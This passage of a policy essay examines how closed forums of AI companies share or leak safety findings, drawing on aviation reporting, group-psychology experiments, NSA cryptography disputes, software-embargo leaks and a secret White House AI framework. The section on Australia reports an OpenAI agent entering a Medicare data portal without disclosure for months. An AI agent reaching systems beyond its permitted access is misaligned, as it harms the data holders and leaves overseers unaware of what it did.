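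Privacy doesn't seem to have made members dissent openly either. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) studied Fed meeting transcripts from 1966 to 1990. Until 1976 the Fed published detailed records of who said what, with a delay of about five years, but for the rest of the period members expected their remarks to stay private. According to UT Austin's summary of this work, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members disagreed constantly but usually presented a united front because the chair had so much power over the decision. A forum of AI companies could have the same problem if one member is much larger than the rest or provides most of the funding.

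There are good reasons to doubt that the Fed results apply to rival companies. Committee members worked for one institution, read the same staff forecasts and had nothing to sell. They worried about how outsiders would judge them, whereas an AI company worries at least as much about its rivals, who are in the room. Its representative may also be repeating lawyer-approved statements, while a central banker can think aloud. The two studies are also about opinions rather than findings. If a central banker stays silent, colleagues still have the same data, but if a company withholds a capability finding, the others don't know that anything is missing.

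The result on preparation seems more likely to carry over. In a meeting that leaves no record, a company can get away with saying that it has seen "some worrying results in biology". It would probably bring the test scores if somebody were going to check its contribution, even five years later.

### What pilots get for reporting

Aviation has a system that asks people to report their own mistakes, and it grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

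The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

Under the system, if a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, although it can still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or a lack of competence, and it isn't available to a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the report as evidence, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

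The reporter's name is on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then send the strip back as proof of filing and remove names and other identifying details from the report. Many reports then go into a database that anyone can search. The ASRS has received more than two million reports, recently roughly 100,000 a year, and says it has never exposed a reporter.

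These reports can reveal that a kind of mistake happens and how, but not how often, as NASA warns users of the database. If reports of planes at the wrong altitude double, pilots may be making more errors, or more of them may have heard about the immunity. The immunity also skews which mistakes get reported, because a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that radar has recorded it and has a strong reason to file, while a pilot whose mistake nobody saw has much less reason to. NASA doesn't verify most of the accounts, and it can alert the FAA to a hazard but can't order anyone to fix it.

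An AI version of the ASRS would need different incentives for reporting. The ASRS publishes reports without identifying the reporter, which works among hundreds of thousands of pilots but would often fail among a handful of AI companies, because readers could guess the source. There may also be no penalty to waive, since discovering that a model can plan hazardous laboratory work is usually not an offence. The companies fear lawsuits and lost business, and NASA's promise would not protect them from either. INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspection body, got its results through pressure from insurers and a regulator rather than through immunity.

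The ASRS takes reports from individuals, including mechanics, cabin crew and air traffic controllers, and this feature would be easier to copy. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are companies, so researchers can't share a finding through the FMF if their company's managers decide not to share it.

### Why do private groups fail to pool what they know?

People often don't tell each other what they know, even when they have no reason to hold back. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while Candidate B had four of each. When every student read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose A.

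For other groups, Stasser and Titus divided up the facts. Each student saw two of A's good points and all four bad ones, along with all four of B's good points and only one bad one. B therefore looked better to most students, although each group of four had all the facts needed to see that A was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Only about 18% of these groups chose A, because they spent their time on the facts everyone already had.

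Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person in a group of four has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Others can also confirm a shared fact once someone raises it, which makes it sound more reliable, while a fact only one person knows tends to drop out of the conversation.

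Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. The groups mentioned far more of their shared facts than their unshared ones. The gap was about two standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether people met in person or communicated by computer.

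None of these students had to fear publicity or a lawsuit, so privacy alone isn't enough. Money doesn't seem to be enough either. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) describes an experiment that paid people for choosing the best candidate, yet the groups did worse than if they had guessed. The analysis pointed to memory as one cause, since even willing people can share only what they remember. People also judge new facts in light of the candidate they already favour. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything relevant.

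The experiments are a poor guide to how AI companies would handle a single dramatic finding, because a company knows when it has an alarming result, whereas the students didn't know they held a unique clue. They fit better when the danger only appears once several dull facts are combined. For example, one company may know that its model can plan hazardous laboratory work with an organism, a second may know that someone has been asking its model about the same organism, and a DNA supplier may know that its screening misses one of the ingredients. Each might think its own piece too minor to mention. The biologists who worried about mirror life were in roughly this position until the immunologists and the people building cells started talking.

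The experiments also suggest some simple remedies. Each company can send in its results on the same form before the meeting, so that nobody has to remember them or wait for a chance to speak. The chair can say at the start which member knows about what. *Uncovering hidden profiles* compared ordinary discussion with groups in which a devil's advocate argued against the favourite. The devil's advocate groups made better decisions but had more personal friction, and their advantage may shrink when the facts are more thoroughly hidden. Friction is a bigger problem in a voluntary forum, where an annoyed member can stop coming.

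### What can members do with what they heard?

A closed forum can also keep people quiet after the meeting. Suppose a company tells the others, under an NDA, how its staff got the model to produce the laboratory plan. Three months later, a team at a second company gets the same result from its own model and wants to publish a warning. NDAs usually exempt information that the recipient already had or develops independently, but the second company may have to prove that the exemption applies. Its lawyers could easily decide that staying silent is cheaper than proving it, and the meeting would then have blocked a warning that the team could otherwise have published.

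A company can protect itself by keeping dated records of its own tests, or by sending attendees who don't work on the same problem. But those attendees are less able to understand what they hear or act on it.

Sharing a finding can also make everyone feel that it is being dealt with. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening. Safety experts in a meeting are in a different position from a student alone in a cubicle, partly because they can see whether anyone else is acting. But once five companies and a government laboratory have all heard about a finding, each can reasonably assume that someone better placed is handling it.

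Paperwork can have the same effect. Engineers at NASA and the contractor Morton Thiokol had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the seal problem in its problem-tracking system, and on 23 January 1986 somebody marked it closed, although nobody had fixed the seals. Five days later a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart. A forum can guard against this by recording who has agreed to do what about each finding, and by when. To avoid antitrust trouble, each company could record only its own plans.

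### The NSA and the cryptographers, 1977–82

A government that learns privately of dangerous research can also ask the researchers to stop. The NSA first got into a public fight over this in the 1970s, when academics began making discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics of codes, which until then had been mostly government work.

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that publishing papers on cryptography or presenting them at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. Meyer turned out to be an NSA employee. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later reached the same conclusion.

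The letter still worked for a while. MIT stopped mailing copies of a paper on RSA, a new encryption method that would later protect much of the internet, until its lawyers had reviewed the law. At a conference that October, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman presented the work of two of his graduate students while they stood beside him, because a university lawyer had advised that Stanford could defend a professor more easily than students.

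The government could also silence people by law. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received an order forbidding him to discuss it. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

In 1980, the American Council on Education set up a group at the urging of Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, who wanted an arrangement that scientists might accept. The group included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. Early the next year, everyone but Davida recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could take the matter to an advisory committee with members from outside the agency, or publish anyway. Davida argued in a minority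 report that even voluntary review would damage research in computing and mathematics, and that the public needed independent experts to test the codes it would rely on.

The NSA seems to have asked for changes in only a few of the papers it received. That is somewhat reassuring, but the count excludes any papers that researchers decided not to write. Funding could also influence research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman didn't want the agency's money because he feared it might come with conditions, and the foundation relented after the story became public.

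In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists in other fields to accept similar reviews or risk a public backlash and harsher laws. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but very little of it through open science, and advised against restricting most university research.

In hindsight, the academics had the better case, though not on every point. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, had worked out essentially the same method as RSA in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997 and made little use of it, while the published version became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the NSA had feared that foreign governments would adopt strong codes and become harder to spy on, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much damage that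 did.

### The encryption findings of 2026

The NSA's interest in outside cryptography research was in the news again in December 2026. This time the research came from AI companies, which had gone to the agency first.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private conversations since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic (2026) confirmed the main point in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly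 told the government.

This is one of the clearest public examples of companies privately telling a government about a capability finding well before announcing it, and the disclosure led to action. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

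The details of the request to stop are less certain. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays this account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether all the companies complied. Reuters reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on such research and that the companies had paused theirs under pressure.

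| Question | What the NSA had said publicly by 8 December |
|---|---|
| Did AI companies privately report discoveries that affect cryptography now in use? | Yes |
| Is the agency slowing down technology? | No, "contrary to reports" |
| Did it ask companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research? | It did not say |
| What is it doing with the companies? | Protecting them from foreign spies while advancing research that improves national security |

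The first answer comes from the warning of 2 December, which PBS News reported in *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The denial comes from a statement six days later, covered in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not address the reported request, though its denial sounds like a rejection of the whole story. An agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still believe it wasn't slowing technology down. The joint statement doesn't mention a request either, though the companies say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

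If the reports are right, the request went further than the 1981 scheme. Under that scheme, the NSA commented on finished papers, the rules were public, and an author could ignore the agency and publish. The reported request concerned the research itself, and nobody has published its terms. The companies also have more to lose than a professor did, since the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models six months earlier.

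There is a serious case for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A small team gives spies fewer targets. Restraint by two or three companies might also delay the next discovery, because this research used unreleased models that very few organisations have, whereas a mathematician in 1977 needed only paper and time.

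The companies answer that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry figures and independent experts make the related argument that controls on research would hurt national security. Anthropic and OpenAI have an obvious interest in keeping their research free of government control, but they also accepted a good deal of secrecy by restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

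Which side is right depends mostly on how an adversary would get the result. A pause helps if the most likely route is theft from an American company. If Chinese researchers would get the result with their own models anyway, a pause mainly leaves defenders unsure how quickly they need to upgrade. The public record doesn't settle this, and the people who know most about it can't discuss it.

Withholding so much also caused alarm. Neither the companies nor the government said which encryption standards were affected or how badly. Without those details, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official assured people that they didn't need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The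 world is not ending*). Naming the affected standards would have calmed some of the alarm, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

The effect on the next company may matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models for a dangerous ability, found signs of it and reported them promptly. If companies that do this are then asked to stop, another company may decide to report later, or not to run the test at all. The government could reduce that risk by putting any such request in writing, with a reason, an end date and someone outside the agency to appeal to. Cryptographers had most of these safeguards in 1981, under a voluntary scheme that covered only their papers.

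## How do closed forums leak?

If the NSA did ask AI companies to pause their cryptography research, it presumably meant the request to stay private. Within weeks, unnamed people had described it to reporters. That is the most familiar kind of leak, but a secret can get out of a closed forum in at least five ways:

- A participant talks to a reporter, a friend or an online forum.
- A participant acts on the information, for example by releasing a repair early, and outsiders notice.
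- An outsider works out the secret from preparations that nobody could hide.
- Somebody steals a record of the discussion, or secretly makes one.
- A member company or government passes the information on, perhaps because a law requires it.

Confidentiality rules deal mainly with the first.

### What are the odds?

Suppose each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking a secret in a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaminsky's meeting in Redmond had 16 people. If p is 1%, the chance of a leak within a year is about 15% for a group of that size, 39% for 50 people and 63% for 100.

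Nobody knows the right value of p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The estimates range from about 4 to about 250 in a million per person per year. Even at the higher figure, a group of 50 has only a 1.2% chance of leaking in a year. Grimes was interested in much larger secrets. By his model, a faked Moon landing would have come out in 3.7 years, according to Schneier on Security's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*.

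The estimates have serious problems. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* relays a complaint that Grimes made a basic mathematical error. His formula allows the chance that a secret has already come out to fall as the people who know it die, which is impossible. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* argues that it is hard to know how many secrets are kept, and Grimes used only secrets that came out, which would make his p too high. But he also assumed that all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 employees knew about PRISM. If only 3,000 knew, p for that case would be ten times higher. Whistleblowers who expose wrongdoing also have a different motive from an engineer who mentions a test result over dinner.

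People don't leak independently either. Colleagues share computers, managers and grievances. If the 50 people include ten from each of five companies, and everyone in a company leaks or keeps quiet together, the chance of a leak falls from 39% to about 5%, although a reporter who got the story would have ten people to confirm it. One careless member raises the chance. If one person in a group of 16 has a 20% chance of leaking and the others have 1%, the group's chance doubles to 31%. A first leak also makes a second more likely, because members see less point in keeping quiet. The formula is useful for comparing a small group with a large one, but not for forecasting leaks.

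### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them in advance. Meltdown and Spectre were attacks that exploited those guesses to let a program read data it should never see, such as another program's passwords. Nearly every modern computer was vulnerable to at least one of them. A Google researcher reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found it independently. The companies eventually agreed on 9 January 2018 as the date to announce it.

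Programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, so they had to repair it in public too. Late in 2017 they began rushing through a large change that separated the system's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, and nobody gave a convincing reason for it. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's chips and explained that those chips didn't let speculative operations reach protected data. Attentive readers could now tell roughly where to look. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January. The next day a researcher in Amsterdam announced that he had reproduced the flaw, and the companies disclosed it six days early.

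The large operating system makers and cloud providers had known for months. Intel had also told some big customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to the Wall Street Journal, but it had not told the US government's cyber warning office. Smaller cloud providers learned from the news and had to organise their response among themselves. The CERT Coordination Center, which had managed the warnings about Kaminsky's flaw, also learned from the news. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon withdrew that advice.

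No known attack used the six lost days. Telling so few people probably did more harm than the leak, because it left capable defenders unprepared. It also didn't prevent the leak, which came from work that had to be done in public. Flerov had drawn a similar inference in 1942, when physics papers stopped appearing.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the patches, so that their software can block attacks from the first day. These companies sign an NDA. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one of them, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking it.

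In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. According to Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which belongs to Microsoft's early-warning programme, Microsoft sent members warnings on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attackers began using the flaw on 7 July, and the patch came out the next day. The patch was incomplete, and by late July intruders had broken into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

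Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the warning. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and critics feared that members were also passing on Microsoft's warnings. The timing fits a leak, but the attackers could have found the flaw themselves or heard about it after the contest. Many of the break-ins might have happened even without a leak, because the first patch was incomplete.

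In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government. Those companies would instead get a general description when the patch came out. This prevents the code from leaking through those reports, but it also leaves the companies' customers less protected on the day of the patch, including many who have nothing to do with spying. An AI forum that admits members from several countries will face the same choice. An NDA can't override a member's duty to its own government, so the forum has to ask about such duties before it shares anything.

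### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a flaw that let attackers take over a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and a third company followed on 24 August, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). They planned to publish the details and the patches together on 22 October. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) explains that they feared AI models could quickly turn news of the flaw into an attack.

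Many organizations had to be told about the PHP vulnerabilities before the public was. Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that PHP's maintainers publish only source code, and most users get PHP from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat. Cloud hosts and firewall companies also needed time to prepare. Close to 100 vendors ended up working under the embargo.

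The php2shell embargo broke in stages. The table combines *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) with the account of Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software distributor Chainguard, as summarised in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) is the source for the attack attempt.

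| Date | What happened | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night | A participant talks |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack | Unknown: a leak or an independent discovery |
| 20 October | An anonymous post, screenshots and the flaws' reference numbers spread online. Calif publishes a video of the attack by mistake. Another security firm, watchTowr, confirms that the flaws are real | Participants and others talk |
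| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes repaired software | A participant acts |
| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned | |

Chainguard's early release gave people a repair, but it also let attackers study that repair while everyone else was still waiting. Lorenc said that other companies had confirmed attacks and that the disclosure guidelines allowed early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a successful attack. Lorenc also said he told the group immediately, while Adermann said nobody had told the PHP team. Barnes sides with Adermann, reasoning that someone is always probing, so a rule that lets probing end an embargo would end every embargo. With so many vendors involved, only one had to decide it was time to release, which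 is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution, as did government websites in four other European countries, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that a week later, attackers had broken into 24 firewalls in four countries and reached a network linked to the US government. Still, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

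The leak probably caused little of the damage. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates mass activity to shortly after the patches, when attackers would have started anyway. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, notes that Cisco's researchers estimated about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, and for those systems a day's difference in timing mattered little. The clearest harm was that distributors who were still packaging the repair lost a day of preparation.

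### A lunch and a hidden recorder

On 17 June 2026, leaders of the G7 countries had a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, with about a dozen technology executives. CNBC reported what was said there the same day. Two unnamed people said Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. One of those two people and a third person said Canada's prime minister had agreed that the United States could lead it. OpenAI openly briefed reporters on what its chief executive had said.

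This leak did little visible harm, because the lunch produced no commitments and apparently no capability findings. But a closed-door meeting offers little confidentiality when several of those present want their position in the news. A company that described its hazardous laboratory plan at such a lunch should expect the press to report it that evening.

The recorder is a more worrying case. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that the device had been there for about two days, that its contents were encrypted, and that on 5 October security staff found a similar one in a bag with the engineer's wallet, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Officials say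 the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer is presumed innocent, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. The public allegations don't establish what the device recorded or whether anyone heard it.

A working recorder in that room, whoever planted it, could have captured a finding, the method behind it and the voices of everyone who discussed it. Keeping no minutes does not protect a forum against this.

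### What does each layer cost?

The damage depends on which of a finding's four layers leaks. PHP2Shell suggests that revealing even the existence of a danger can do harm. According to Lorenc, Chainguard knew only that something was coming in PHP, yet it found the flaw within hours using a basic prompt to an AI model. An OpenAI researcher quoted by TechTarget said that when the rumour spread on 20 October, people everywhere immediately started looking for the flaw and trying to build attacks. Searching has become very cheap. Searchlight Cyber says its team found a comparable flaw in July 2026 in WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, with about ten hours of work by an AI model and $25 of computing.

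A software flaw is unusually easy to look for because the person searching can run an attack and see whether it works. Someone who hears that a model can plan hazardous laboratory work still needs a comparable model and a way to check the plan. The hint therefore helps rival developers and governments most. It also helps more when it narrows the search. A rival would learn very little from "our model has a problem in biology", but might learn exactly what to test from the name of the organism or the difficult step.

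A leaked score mainly reveals to rivals and thieves whose model is ahead. Scores are also easily distorted or misread when they circulate without context. During the PHP2Shell rumours, screenshots gave the flaw the maximum severity of 10, when the official figure was 9.2. That error changed nothing, but a leaked biology score with no human baseline could easily cause needless panic or false comfort.

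Leaking elicitation methods is more harmful, though new safeguards can make them much less useful unless people have already downloaded the model. Leaking the outputs is the most harmful, because a working recipe stays useful whatever happens to the model. After that, the company could only strengthen defences elsewhere.

### Which defences are worth the trouble?

**Small groups** make leaks less likely but leave out people who could help. Debian's users would have stayed exposed for longer if the PHP maintainers had told only the finders, and Intel's caution in 2018 hurt smaller cloud providers. A forum can regain some of that help by choosing members who can act on a finding. For the laboratory plan, one contact at each large DNA supplier may be more useful than ten more AI researchers.

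Staged detail involves more people without telling them everything. Suppose 10 of the 50 people know the method and the other 40 know only that an update is coming. At p = 1%, the chance that the method leaks drops from 39% to about 10%. The chance that its existence leaks is still 39%, and knowing that much was enough for Chainguard. People who get a vague warning may also put it aside or work on the wrong repair. Staging works best when recipients can do their part without the dangerous information. For example, a DNA supplier can add a sequence to its screening software without learning how a model came up with it.

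Leaks are most likely near the end of an embargo, when the group is largest and its preparations are most visible. Meltdown and Spectre stayed secret for seven months and came out six days early, and PHP2Shell lasted ten weeks and came out two days early. Attackers used the SharePoint flaw one day before the patch, possibly because a member leaked it. If the risk were even over time, a group of 100 people with a 63% chance of a leak in a year would have an 18% chance in ten weeks and a 4% chance in two. Cutting a month from the start of an embargo therefore helps less than it would under even risk, and it gives the people writing the repair a month less. Telling the largest group as late as possible is probably better, though distributors then have to hurry, and hurried patches can break things.

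The easiest defence is to write a public statement in advance and agree on who can end the embargo and what evidence would justify ending it. By the time Chainguard and the PHP Foundation argued about whether probing counted as an attack, the answer no longer mattered. Daubois writes that people spreading the rumours kept recommending one setting as the fix and left out the real stopgap. A ready statement could have corrected the rumours within the hour, although naming the stopgap would also have given attackers a clue. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement on cryptography two days after the New York Times story.

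The company with the laboratory plan would need only a short draft statement saying that its testers found a dangerous ability in a model that is not yet on sale, that it has told the authorities and the suppliers who can help, and that it will say more by a certain date. The draft could itself leak, and the company's lawyers will dislike approving it before they must. Publishing it would confirm that the ability exists, so the company should hold it back until a rumour has already made that public.

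## What does the public lose, and what can be given back?

A closed forum disadvantages people outside it even if it never leaks. People in danger may get no warning, and outside researchers can't check the evidence. Legislators have to judge a policy they can't read, and uninvited companies may face rules they have never seen. The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026 is the main American example of the last three problems. The clearest recent example of a missing warning comes from Australia.

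### Who goes unwarned?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, because officials could not find out that the harm was small until someone told them to look.

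When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the agent's developer may have the only record of it. Data breach laws handle this situation badly. Australia's law, like most, puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. A forum of AI companies doesn't fill this gap, because the organisation at risk is seldom a member.

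It is often harder to decide who to warn about a capability finding. If a model can plan hazardous laboratory work, everyone is at some risk, and warning everyone would mean publishing the finding. The company can still warn those able to act, such as DNA suppliers and public health agencies.

### Why won't the White House publish its framework?

The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials justified the secrecy by citing national security and ongoing changes to the document. TechRadar adds that some of the tests could contain classified information. But an unnamed White House official seemed to concede that the framework itself was unclassified, telling reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons, although officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote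 the framework.

These reasons justify keeping parts of the framework secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works". Unlike the tests, a list of deadlines and responsible officials would give an attacker or a developer little help. A public version could leave out the storage arrangements, which may help thieves find a powerful unreleased model held by the government. It could also carry a date and a version number, as government documents usually do when agencies expect to revise them.

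Congress has to decide whether to renew the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the secrecy makes that decision harder. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July, relies on those protections, and a senior official said that without a renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that the administration had not shown Congress the programme's terms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on advanced AI, called the decision to block the framework's release disappointing. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

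Smaller companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download don't know whether they could submit a model for review. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But being left out spares them a review of up to 30 days, which could help them catch up with the leaders.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text of its AI framework, as first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, led the group with the Center for Democracy and Technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the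 framework says. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, separately complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Critics with such different views would probably disagree about the framework itself, but they can't debate its contents until they have read it.

Other governments are uninformed too. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

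### What has the lawsuit produced?

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask four agencies for the framework. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

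The first documents arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages from the White House science office that were almost entirely blanked out. They showed very little except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies and withheld everything, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government still had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list.

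| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, the 2015 cyber law, and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, June to September | 46 | National security, the 2015 cyber law, and confidential business information |

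The third claim looks the strongest. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, and the *Critical Mass* and *Argus Leader* rulings protect that kind of information well.

The claims about the framework are easier to challenge. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, though officials may classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official approves. The 2015 law protects threat information that companies share, and it is not obvious that this includes rules written by the government. The privilege exemption protects communications within the government, and in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers an agency had exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests. The White House showed the framework to such outsiders, although it could reply that it never let them keep a copy.

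The draft order is also an odd answer to the question about legal authority. It predates the signed order by nine days and the framework by about ten weeks, so it can't contain a legal opinion on the finished text. Nothing on the list is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

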